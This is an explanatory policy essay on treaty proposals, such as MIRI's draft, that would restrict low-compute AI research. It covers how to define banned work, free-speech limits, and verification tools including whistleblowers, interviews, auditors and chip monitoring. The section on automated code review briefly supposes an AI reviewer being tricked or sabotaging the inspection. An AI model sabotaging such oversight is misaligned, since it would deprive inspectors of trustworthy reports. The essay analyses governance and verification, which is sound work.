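A researcher might break the rules by accidentally discovering a method that turns out to be general, and both drafts try to provide for this. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would require each government to make a national agency responsible for keeping in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishing violations, and running a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The agency would share the reports with the Research Controls division. MIRI's version is nearly identical. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's incident-reporting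 procedures and the government's instructions for handling leaks of classified information.

The article obliges governments to build the system but doesn't expressly oblige researchers to use it, so national laws would have to do that. It also doesn't clearly protect researchers from punishment for reporting their own discoveries. A separate article protects whistleblowers who report serious risks in good faith, but it seems to be intended for reports about other people.

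Containing a discovery would be harder than reporting it. If someone found a way to train an AGI on one graphics card, the report would go to a division with a representative from every member state. MIRI's agreement also requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. That helps the two countries check on each other, but it would give a dangerous method to the two governments best able to use it. The national agency could instead report that a discovery had happened and how serious it was, and share the method with only a few people. Other governments would then have to trust the agency's report, but Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement for governments that do not trust each other.

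### One robot under four definitions

Suppose four university researchers build a learning system for a robot hand. They model it on the columns of the cortex, much as the Thousand Brains Project does, and it learns to grip an unfamiliar object after a few touches. It runs on one gaming graphics card, an RTX 4090. Even if the card ran all year at its peak speed for 16-bit training, about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it would perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half the amount that needs approval under either draft.

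This hypothetical project might produce a system that grips objects well and does nothing else, or the researchers might discover that the same learning rule works just as well for language, mathematics and planning, and so have found a route to AGI. Nobody on the team knows at the start which will happen. An ideal definition would allow the gripper but stop the general learner before anyone finished it.

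#### By method

Under a rule based on method, officials would look only at how the system works. The book's treaty would probably cover the robot project in both endings, because it restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware. Its clause on other paradigms might not apply, because neither draft defines machine learning and the team could argue that a system that learns from touch is machine learning. If the system never became more than a gripper, the treaty would have led to needless monitoring, or needlessly ended the project if the division banned it.

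A narrower rule could instead fail to cover research the treaty is meant to restrict. In an online discussion of MIRI's agreement, a commenter suggested forbidding searches through a very wide range of possible algorithms. That rule would affect Ndea's program search, but it might well not cover the robot's system, which only adjusts its models of objects, even if that system turned out to be general.

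Categories of method also become outdated quickly. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AlphaGo, a leading system in 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages in which developers now build and use language models. Scher and colleagues warn that banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent paradigms that fall outside the definition.

#### By purpose

The general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons is based on purpose. If purpose were the only test for AI research, the robot project would be legal. That would be right for the gripper but disastrous for the general learner. The rule would, however, cover the Thousand Brains Project because its stated aim is human-level thought, even though its software so far only recognises household objects. Researchers would soon learn to avoid the rule by understating their aims.

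The commenter proposed two ways to make a purpose harder to fake. A treaty could require researchers to declare a specific task, such as steering a car, and rule out very broad tasks, such as predicting text. It could also require them to explain why their approach is promising, using reasons specific to their field. Asking for reasons would work better on the robot project. If the team's grant application argued that the method should work because it copies how the whole cortex learns, that reason would have little to do with hands, and an official should ask for more information.

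#### By resulting capability

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines limits on computation with a ban on developing human-level AI, AGI and ASI. The ban would not cover the robot project at first, because a machine that grips cups does not fit any of those categories. If the system turned out to be general, the ban might not apply until the team had nearly built a prohibited system.

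*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a similar criticism of proposals that define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A rule with that definition could not take effect until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. MIRI's agreement and the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* are partly open to this objection, because both define ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *Article II* of the book's treaty softens the problem by treating any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build ASI, and MIRI's text has the same clause. But those limits apply to the number of operations, and the robot project stays below them.

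The lawyer would instead make developers liable for reaching a risky earlier stage, whatever they intended, as laws on product safety and export controls already do. Clear thresholds would define that stage. The number of training operations can be a threshold for large models, but nobody has a comparable number for a new paradigm. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offers a looser measure. Its definition of an "algorithmic improvement" includes advances that reduce the computation or data AI needs. The robot's system might meet that definition just by learning a grip from fewer touches than rival systems.

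The commenter on MIRI's agreement suggested testing for generality directly. Testers could copy the robot's learning system into another field, such as board games, and ban it if it worked well there. Or they could remove its built-in knowledge of hands and objects and see whether it still learned. Either test might identify the general learner well before it became an AGI. But many ordinary tools would also count as general, since the same type of neural network can sort holiday photographs and medical scans. And testers can examine a system only after somebody has built it, so a ban would come too late to prevent the discovery.

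#### By a list of permitted work

A list of permitted work can name techniques or fields. MIRI's list of approved techniques applies only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP. If a treaty extended that list to small projects, the robot team would need permission before it began, as would almost everyone else with a new idea, because its untried model of the cortex would not be on the list. If the treaty listed permitted fields instead and included robotics, the team could start without permission, and nobody would check whether its learning rule was general.

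| Definition | If the system only ever grips objects | If its learning rule turns out to be general |
|---|---|---|
| Method: the book's Article VIII | Restricted unnecessarily | Restricted from the start |
| Purpose: a specific task | Allowed | Missed |
| Capability: a ban on AGI and ASI | Allowed | Missed until nearly complete |
| Capability: tests in other fields | Possibly restricted unnecessarily | Restricted after the discovery |
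| List of permitted techniques | Restricted unnecessarily | Restricted from the start |
| List of permitted fields | Allowed | Missed |

Any rule that would restrict the general learner from the start would also restrict the gripper. Officials cannot separate the two unless somebody can tell early on which methods will generalise, and researchers are far from agreeing on that.

MIRI's treaty text exempts work on specific applications only if it does not advance general capabilities. A robot project could therefore be legal or restricted depending on its results, and the team would find out which only afterwards. This makes the system for reporting accidental discoveries far more important for this kind of research than for large training runs, whose developers know when they are crossing a limit.

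A treaty could also combine two of the rules by treating controlled and banned research differently. Teams would have to register if their work fell under a broad definition by method, and they would have to stop if their system passed a threshold on tests in other fields. The robot team could then keep working on its gripper while the division tested the system from time to time. This would not prevent the discovery, but officials would learn of it early. Neither draft describes such an arrangement, but the division could adopt it under either one.

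### Vagueness

Neither draft would tell the robot team clearly what it was allowed to do, and the penalties could be heavy. Scher and colleagues want penalties that are proportionate but strong enough to deter. They also suggest that governments consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build ASI. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer worries instead that companies would find ways around loose wording, especially if the only penalty were a fine after the event. Courts can tolerate some ambiguity in the definitions of ordinary crimes because a mistake there does not endanger civilisation.

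Defenders of the drafts can reply that specialists would settle the hard cases one at a time. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration already makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret, and Scher and colleagues want the Research Controls division to do the same for AI. Researchers who want to obey the rules could ask before they started, but often nobody would know yet how to answer a question like the robot team's.

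The reply also requires a lot of trust in the division. The commenter said MIRI's article amounted to having a committee decide what counts as AGI research, and worried that the committee could give in to pressure for fewer restrictions while still appearing to have drawn a sensible boundary. One of the drafters said the team had no good answers yet about the details and might well spend a couple of months on them.

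Later work has not settled which research a treaty should restrict. Scher left that question outside the scope of his 2026 paper on verification. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives only examples, such as research that increases general-purpose AI capabilities or advances distributed training.

Governments could reduce the unfairness by matching penalties to how clear each rule is. Failure to register a project is easy to define, so a government could punish it regardless of intent, much as the lawyer recommends. Imprisoning researchers for advancing towards ASI would be fair only if they knew their work did so or had ignored a warning from the division.

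### Neuroscience and ordinary computing

MIRI lists connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, among the paradigms that a treaty might restrict, but it is also basic neuroscience. Read literally, the book's clause would not restrict most of this work, since a map of a mouse's brain is not an AI paradigm. Yet if Byrnes is right about the cortex, the decisive discovery could come from a neuroscience laboratory that had no plans to build AI, and a treaty that ignored neuroscience would miss it. Covering the whole field could hold back research on brain diseases.

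The restrictions could also hamper ordinary computing. Both drafts define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers, but they want it to cover more than language models because they cannot predict what ASI will look like. Under the book's treaty, this breadth means that a new logic-based approach to planning delivery routes would count as restricted research, while an ordinary neural network for the same job probably would not.

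Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope that the damage outside AI will be negligible, even if the restrictions within AI have to be fairly broad. This hope is more plausible for restrictions on language model research than for restrictions on brain research. A compromise would leave the study of real brains unrestricted and restrict only turning a theory of the cortex into working software. This rule would hardly affect most neuroscientists, but the theory would be public, and anyone could write the software in secret.

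At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for research that combines DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The biologists could name these experiments because they already knew which microbes caused serious disease. AI researchers have no similar list of dangerous experiments for paradigms that do not work yet.

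*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) suggests that a clear boundary could also let researchers who don't want to build AGI establish their own areas of work, which would give them less reason to fight regulation as a whole.

### Freedom of speech

Both drafts would require governments to stop people from publishing and teaching banned research. In the United States, that could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The US government has restricted technical information before, with mixed results.

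The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 comes closest to what the drafters want. Under it, information about making or using atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials decide that it can be published safely. This "born secret" doctrine applies even to research that people do on their own without ever having worked for the government. Congress relaxed the system in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the information and build a civilian nuclear industry.

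It is still unclear whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case because a ruling would no longer have made a practical difference, so the Supreme Court never decided the question.

Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. For decades, US export rules classed it as a weapon, alongside missiles and tanks. When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court agreed that source code is a form of speech. A federal appeals court took a similar view in another case in 2000. By then the methods had already spread. Activists had printed encryption algorithms in books and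 on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program on the internet. The government dropped most of its controls on retail and open-source encryption in 2000.

Scher and colleagues cite the encryption rules as a precedent for containing AI research. They also mention secrecy orders, which can forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions, and export rules under which telling a foreign colleague about a controlled technology counts as exporting it. These laws show that the government can restrict technical knowledge for a long time, but not that it can keep popular software from spreading.

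Low-compute AI research is more like encryption than bomb design. Nuclear secrets often consist of particular figures and designs that a censor can learn to recognise, and using them still requires enriched uranium or plutonium. A new learning algorithm could look like thousands of others, and using it may require only a computer.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how well a US law classifying AI research might hold up in court. Mark and Scher think the Constitution significantly limits what the government can do and the First Amendment may protect algorithms to some degree. Mark did most of the analysis, which MIRI's research team calls a starting point because the subject is outside the team's expertise.

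A ban on running an experiment would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a ban on describing one. Banning only the experiments might be enough for large models, because someone who reads a description still needs thousands of chips to use it. But someone who read how to build an AGI on one graphics card could build it. A treaty would therefore need speech restrictions most for low-compute research, and a single country that allowed publication could undo those restrictions for all the others.

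## How could inspectors check research that needs little hardware?

Inspectors would have to rely mainly on people, such as insiders who report a secret project or researchers who answer questions about their work. How well these methods work depends on how many people a project involves, not how many chips it uses, and developing a new paradigm might take only a handful of people. Hardware checks would help only if the new paradigm eventually had to run on a large cluster.

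### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. He picked them from a longer list and ranked them by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks. Many have precedents in other fields, but he did not test any of them on AI research.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and hidden data centres, like a Manhattan Project for ASI. An established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek generally obeys the law and is known to inspectors, but it could make rapid progress if it cheated. Rogue academics and other poorly funded researchers might continue their research out of conviction. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from finding a new paradigm.

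Any of the three could do low-compute research. The most important factor for inspectors is whether the local government would help or obstruct them. A government could use ordinary police powers to stop a rogue academic, but it would obstruct an investigation of its own secret project. It might also protect an academic whose work looked promising.

Scher groups the mechanisms by what they target. They differ greatly in how well they would work against a project with few chips:

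| Group | Mechanisms | If the research needs few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8, including whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews and searches | All can still work |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12, including auditors, code review and record-keeping | Ten can still work, but only inside organisations that inspectors know about. The other two cover the design and manufacture of chips |
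| Checking how declared chips are used | 5, including review of training runs | They miss any work on undeclared chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3, which limit the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research | They can delay a project but not reveal it |

Non-proliferation would do least against the approaches whose inventors have already published their code, such as the small puzzle networks.

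### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied who whistleblowers are and why they come forward, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases cover 15 industries between 1978 and 2020.

At least 90 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. That is encouraging for a treaty on ASI, since people inside a secret project might fear the result themselves. But employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases (a range because the records are incomplete), and four whistleblowers received death threats.

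The sample is small and contains only people who succeeded in reporting something, so it can't show how often insiders stay silent. It also comes mostly from large organisations, with a median of about 38,000 employees. A low-compute project might have four people, while Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. They think the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

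Suppose that each insider independently has a 1 or 5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the size of the team matters:

```
chance that somebody reports = 1 − (1 − p)^n

                   p = 1%      p = 5%
4 insiders           4%         19%
30 insiders         26%         79%
287 insiders        94%        over 99%
```

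The real chance for the small team is probably even lower, because its leader can choose people she trusts. Somebody working alone has no colleagues to report her. MIRI's draft agreement therefore protects suppliers and anyone else with relevant information, as well as employees. Outsiders sometimes expose wrongdoing, but only two of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample were definitely outsiders.

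Time is also a problem. In these cases, sustained wrongdoing with a known end typically lasted about three years, but Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to producing ASI within two years.

#### Rewards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher puts total payments at more than $2 billion since 2010. He recommends the scheme as a model, as do Beri and Baker.

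Rewarding informants with a share of the fine would suit low-compute research badly, because a small team has little money to pay a fine. If a court fined a team $500,000, about the price of sixteen H100s, an informant receiving 10% to 30% would get $50,000 to $150,000. Informants may stand to lose much more. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A treaty body would probably have to offer large fixed rewards from its own budget.

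Large rewards could also encourage false accusations, for instance between rival laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently. Scher and colleagues object that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect, and their draft agreement leaves rewards out.

#### Protection and asylum

MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation and cancel any contract that stopped people from reporting violations. It would also require member states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help in leaving safely. Asylum matters most for secret state projects, because reporting a government is dangerous for anyone who still lives under it.

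Scher and colleagues think that international refugee law may need an amendment to cover AI whistleblowers. They also cite two American precedents, a 1949 law that allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Current laws would protect few people who might report low-compute research. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 and is aimed at large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Sixteen H100s would take about 500 years to do that much computation. A federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies but was still pending in early November, according to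 The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), written by Abra Ganz and Karl Koch for a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes two further gaps in whistleblower laws. Many AI workers in the United States are not citizens, and an employer can punish them by withdrawing its sponsorship of their visas. The laws can also miss volunteers, so they may not protect people on a small research project that has no employees.

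People also need a safe way to report. An employer that watches its staff could see them use an ordinary hotline or website. Baker and colleagues propose that a declared organisation regularly send employees to an office that inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had made a report. Members of an undeclared team wouldn't have these visits, so they would need an anonymous channel instead.

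### Interviews

Interviews can reveal violations that the interviewees want to hide, because several people may struggle to keep a false story consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at a facility. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields.

The researcher's own government could observe the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues would also limit questions to a narrow subject agreed in advance, so that inspectors couldn't collect trade or military secrets. The observer is a reasonable safeguard for an honest scientist, but a scientist working on her government's secret project is unlikely to admit it in front of one of its officials. Interviews therefore seem more promising against private projects than state ones.

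Inspectors would also need a reason to interview the right person. MIRI's draft would have them track where relevant researchers work, so that a gap in someone's employment could prompt an interview. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists. Similar programmes could give AI researchers a good alternative to illegal work. But they would give less assurance about low-compute research, because someone with a legal job could still do it in the evenings.

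Lie detectors are more controversial. Scher includes them in his catalogue and suggests funding better ones, although he notes that polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening. The CIA and the National Security Agency still use them on all their personnel. Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend developing better ones, because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right, because a reliable detector would be as useful for identifying dissidents as secret AI researchers, and an unreliable one would mostly add false alarms.

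### How many researchers would inspectors have to watch?

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues counted several groups to estimate how many people matter to frontier AI development. A narrow count gives only thousands, but Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

The narrow count starts with the 2,708 contributors named in the announcements of six models or model families, including GPT-5 and Llama 3. It then rises to about 5,000 to allow for other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, that had not published enough detail. The number of people who really matter may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

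To see what these numbers would mean in practice, suppose that one inspector can hold four interviews a day on 200 days a year, or 800 a year:

| Group | Approximate size | Inspectors needed to interview everyone once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 | 7 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 88 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 1,250 |
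| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million, within a range of several million to tens of millions | 12,500 |

A treaty body could easily question everyone in the first group, and probably everyone in the second. One MIRI researcher guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important people stopped working on them. He calls this a gut estimate, but the general argument is sound if progress depends on rare skills.

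However, all of this concerns the people who build today's leading models. Many of the people developing alternatives work elsewhere, for example at Samsung, Cognizant and the Thousand Brains Project. A list of staff at the top AI companies would leave out nearly all of them. A list of people who attend AI conferences would include more of them, but it would miss a neuroscientist who had never attended one.

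Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but they acknowledge that work on an alternative paradigm "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

The estimate may still be about right for known alternatives. Most of the groups pursuing them have published papers or given public talks, so an agency could draw up a fairly good list of their members in a few weeks. The estimate would fail for an approach that nobody has recognised as a route to AGI, because inspectors would have no list of experts to start from. They could list millions of neuroscientists, mathematicians and programmers instead, but they could not interview so many people properly, and the treaty would then subject much of science to surveillance.

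### Published science and secret intelligence

The IAEA systematically reads the open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks a treaty body could do the same for AI. This would cost little and wouldn't invade anyone's privacy. It could show which new methods were improving quickly, and who was working on them, before or soon after a treaty took effect. It would be less useful for finding violators, since only those willing to break the rules openly would keep publishing.

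Scher also suggests that researchers doing controlled work submit their results for review before publication. That could stop a dangerous method from spreading to everyone with a suitable computer. But it would delay legitimate science, and the reviewers would hold a collection of the most dangerous unpublished ideas, which spies and thieves would want. Automated screening could shorten the delay but would not by itself protect the collection.

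Intelligence services can look for people who do not publish their research by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and following payments. Baker and colleagues note that, unlike interviews or audits, this does not require the suspected country's cooperation. They add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. MIRI's draft would have countries share their findings with the treaty body under strict confidentiality. To find a small team, the services would depend mainly on informants and intercepted messages.

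A related method is the sting operation, in which an undercover officer pretends to recruit for an illegal project to see who is willing to join. This might catch someone looking for partners or chips to rent, but not a team that already had both.

#### The surveillance objection

The more a treaty relied on intelligence gathering, the more innocent scientists governments would have to watch. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a government that wanted to search a critic's home might claim that she was doing banned research on her computer. The claim would be hard to disprove, because low-compute research requires only an ordinary computer.

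Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an ASI it could control, one to ten people might hold unrivalled power with almost no public oversight. They also point out that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and restrict some research.

The reply may justify a treaty as a whole, at least for readers who share its view of ASI, but it does not show that watching scientists is safe. The reply is also more convincing for large clusters than for small projects. Inspectors who count chips deal mostly with a few companies, but those looking for low-compute research would have to investigate individuals, sometimes at home, and a watch list of researchers could outlast the treaty.

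To reduce these risks, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. Scher favours automated checks that involve a human only when they detect something relevant.

Courts may also limit what inspectors can search. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they make Google hand over location data for the phones near a crime scene (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Searching similar data for unknown AI projects would probably face the same kind of legal challenge. American inspectors would have a stronger legal position if they had a specific suspect and a warrant.

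### Warrants and short-notice inspections

A search can produce the strongest evidence, such as code, notes and trained models, even if the project ran on a single graphics card. But searches are more useful when inspectors already have a suspicion to confirm.

Scher proposes international warrants. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. A purely national system might be too lenient with the government's own projects, while foreign officials with unrestricted access might abuse it. Requiring a warrant is probably the best available safeguard against searches meant to find secrets or harass opponents, as long as the judge can refuse requests from powerful members.

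MIRI's draft has a different procedure, called a challenge inspection:

1. A member asks for an inspection, or the treaty body's own analysis suggests one.
2. The Executive Council must agree by consensus.
3. The host country must give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and check people and vehicles that leave it.
4. Inspectors whom both sides have approved carry out the search, and pass on only what concerns the treaty.

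Requiring consensus is a serious weakness because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention the host country cannot refuse one.

The 24-hour limit suits large sites better than small ones. Iraq needed about 100 trucks to move its calutron parts, and inspectors could photograph the trucks. Officials watching a laboratory's gate could not see staff send its software away over the internet, and even a few minutes' delay might be too long to preserve the evidence.

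The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the number. That protects governments from harassment and may be enough for large data centres. But if a monitoring system flagged 1,000 small clusters in one country, most of them compliant, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all.

### Auditors and code review in declared organisations

Inspectors would already know about some of the organisations doing low-compute research, because these organisations used to develop AI or had registered controlled projects. Inspectors could examine what these organisations do without having to find them first.

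Both Scher and MIRI's draft suggest placing full-time auditors in organisations with a high risk of breaking the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in an AI laboratory could read research plans, attend meetings and ask why somebody was working on a particular method, regardless of how much computing power the laboratory had.

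AI research is harder to audit than a power plant, because inspectors know what a safe power plant looks like. An auditor watching a team build a robot hand might not know whether the hand's learning rule would also work for mathematics. Only a few people might understand a new paradigm well enough to judge it. There would also be too few auditors to put one in every university group with an unusual idea, so somebody would have to decide in advance which groups were risky.

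Foreign auditors could also leak what they learned. MIRI's draft says their reports should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but another article forbids the treaty body from withholding anything from the United States and China. Negotiators would have to resolve that conflict before many companies or governments would trust the auditors.

#### Letting an AI system read the code

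Automated code review might solve part of the problem. An AI system would read an organisation's programs, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. It might report that a program contained a new training algorithm, for example, without showing them the program. This would protect secrets better than a human auditor could, and inspectors could afford to use it in many small laboratories.

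Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors would have to be sure that every relevant program went through the review, and that the AI reviewer was skilled, hard to trick and not sabotaging the process.

New paradigms would also be hard for a reviewer to catch. Research code is full of new ideas, so a reviewer that flagged all of them would overwhelm the inspectors. A reviewer that flagged only the important ones would have to identify which ideas lead towards AGI, and human experts disagree about that. An important change can also be very small, like the loop in the Tiny Recursive Model.

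#### Paperwork and monitored computers

A cheaper option for declared organisations is to have researchers register their plans before starting controlled work and keep records that inspectors could request later. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and only those foreseeable from the plans. It would also make violations harder to excuse, since anyone caught doing unregistered controlled work would have broken a clear rule.

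Scher also suggests that employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, sign regular statements that no restricted research is under way. He admits that this would not stop a highly competent violator. The measure makes even less sense for a group of four working on the same project.

More intrusive options include software that monitors employees' computers and secure offices where nobody may bring a personal device. Companies and intelligence agencies already use both, but putting foreign inspectors in charge would be new. Such measures could stop employees from running secret experiments at work, but they could still develop their ideas at home and test them on their own computers. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor home computers too, and few people would accept the intrusion.

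### Catching a new method when it scales up

Inspectors could also catch a new method when its inventors needed a large cluster to scale it up. Nearly all such clusters would be monitored under a treaty, so a secret team would be tempted to use a monitored one.

Scher proposes that anyone who wants to train a model on a monitored cluster submit the code first. An automated system would compare the methods in the code with known ones. If it found a new method that could matter for frontier AI, inspectors would stop the run and ask where the method came from. An unexplained advance would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

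This check has a great advantage over the methods for finding covert projects, because inspectors only have to read what people submit and don't have to know beforehand that a team exists. It is also easier than reviewing a laboratory's research code. MIRI's draft would allow only approved techniques in medium-sized training runs, so a reviewer could stop a run that used an unfamiliar technique without deciding whether the technique could lead to AGI. However, honest users, such as a hospital with a better way to analyse scans, would also have to wait for approval.

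The draft would apply this check to training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher suggests that a treaty could instead cover all training on monitored clusters. Inspectors would then learn of more experiments, but they still could not check training on unmonitored chips.

A MIRI researcher has guessed that monitoring would miss chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s. Most would probably be scattered among different owners. If one government controlled the equivalent of 10,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling on all training, in about three days. It could then scale up a new method without submitting code. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions.

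The check fails if a paradigm never needs a large cluster. A team would discover the method, train the system and run it on its own few chips, so the team would have no reason to submit anything for inspection. Inspectors might encounter the method only if the team had already built AGI and wanted to run thousands of copies of it on monitored chips.

### How ready are these methods?

Governments could fairly soon introduce many of the methods that suit low-compute research. Scher expects whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering to be straightforward to set up, whereas many of the checks on chips still need research. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that some of that research will take a long time and must start early.

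Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about data centres. They think governments that made a serious effort could verify rules on AI development there within a few years. That would greatly strengthen the check on scaling up, but small projects would be almost as hard to find as before.

| Mechanism | Evidence it yields | Weakness for low-compute work | Readiness |
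|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | An insider's account, perhaps with documents | Few insiders, or none | Established in finance, with gaps in AI law |
| Interviews | Admissions or inconsistent stories | Inspectors may not know whom to ask | Ready, with precedents |
| Monitoring published science | New methods and the people behind them | Violators can stop publishing | Ready |
| Intelligence gathering | Messages, payments and informants' reports | Little activity to notice | Ready, within legal limits |
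| Warrants and short-notice inspections | Code, notes, models and hardware | Need a specific suspect, and software moves quickly | Established in law, but an international system would be new |
| Resident auditors | Direct knowledge of plans and daily work | Cover only known organisations | Precedent in nuclear power, but few experts in new paradigms |
| Automated code review | Possible violations in code and logs | May not recognise an important new method | Similar tools exist, but need adapting and securing |
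| Registration and record-keeping | Declared plans and a trail to check | Secret teams would not register | Mostly administrative |
| Review of training on monitored clusters | A new method at the point of scaling up | Sees nothing if the method never needs a large cluster | Needs technical development and wide monitoring of chips |
| Lie detection | A weak sign that somebody may be lying | Unreliable, and needs a suspect | Polygraphs exist, but not a reliable screening tool |

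## What could governments do about the research they cannot verify?

Most responses available to governments either slow progress on large clusters or make it easier to see. They would help if researchers found better methods for today's models or a new paradigm that needs scaling up. If a new paradigm worked on a few chips, governments would depend mostly on somebody reporting the discovery in time, and on being prepared if nobody did.

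| Response | Better methods for today's models | Paradigm that needs scaling up | Paradigm that works on a few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the thresholds | Helps for some years | Helps a little | Would mean monitoring home computers |
| Keep chips in a few large data centres | Helps | Helps | Hardly helps |
| Limit AI systems that can do research | Slows the work | Slows the work | Slows the work |
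| Declare large training runs in advance | Shows the runs but not their efficiency | Gives some warning | Shows nothing |
| Move companies' computing power away from research | Slows the work | Slows the work | Might reveal a project inside a company |
| Sanctions, seizure and force | Helps | Helps | Helps only if somebody reports the project |
| Prepare for dangerous AI | Helps | Helps | Helps, though probably not against an ASI |

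### Lowering the thresholds

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the treaty body could lower its limits as methods improved. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor falls threefold a year too. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines, so a limit that starts at sixteen H100s would reach home computers fairly quickly:

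| Limit on unmonitored hardware | If requirements fall 3-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 months | 11 months | 1.7 years |
| 1 H100 | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 6.8 years |
| A third of an H100 (a stronger home computer) | 3.5 years | 5.2 years | 9.5 years |
| A tenth of an H100 (a weaker one) | 4.6 years | 6.8 years | 12.5 years |

These times assume that research continues at its old pace. If a treaty slowed it tenfold, governments could keep lowering the thresholds for decades. Lowering thresholds can't replace restrictions on research, because it is practical only while those restrictions work.

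Each reduction would also give inspectors more training runs to watch. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that monitoring every training run above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20, which a single H100 can complete in about three days. Monitoring also gets harder by default as the world's total computing power grows. Governments have so far worked with high thresholds. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

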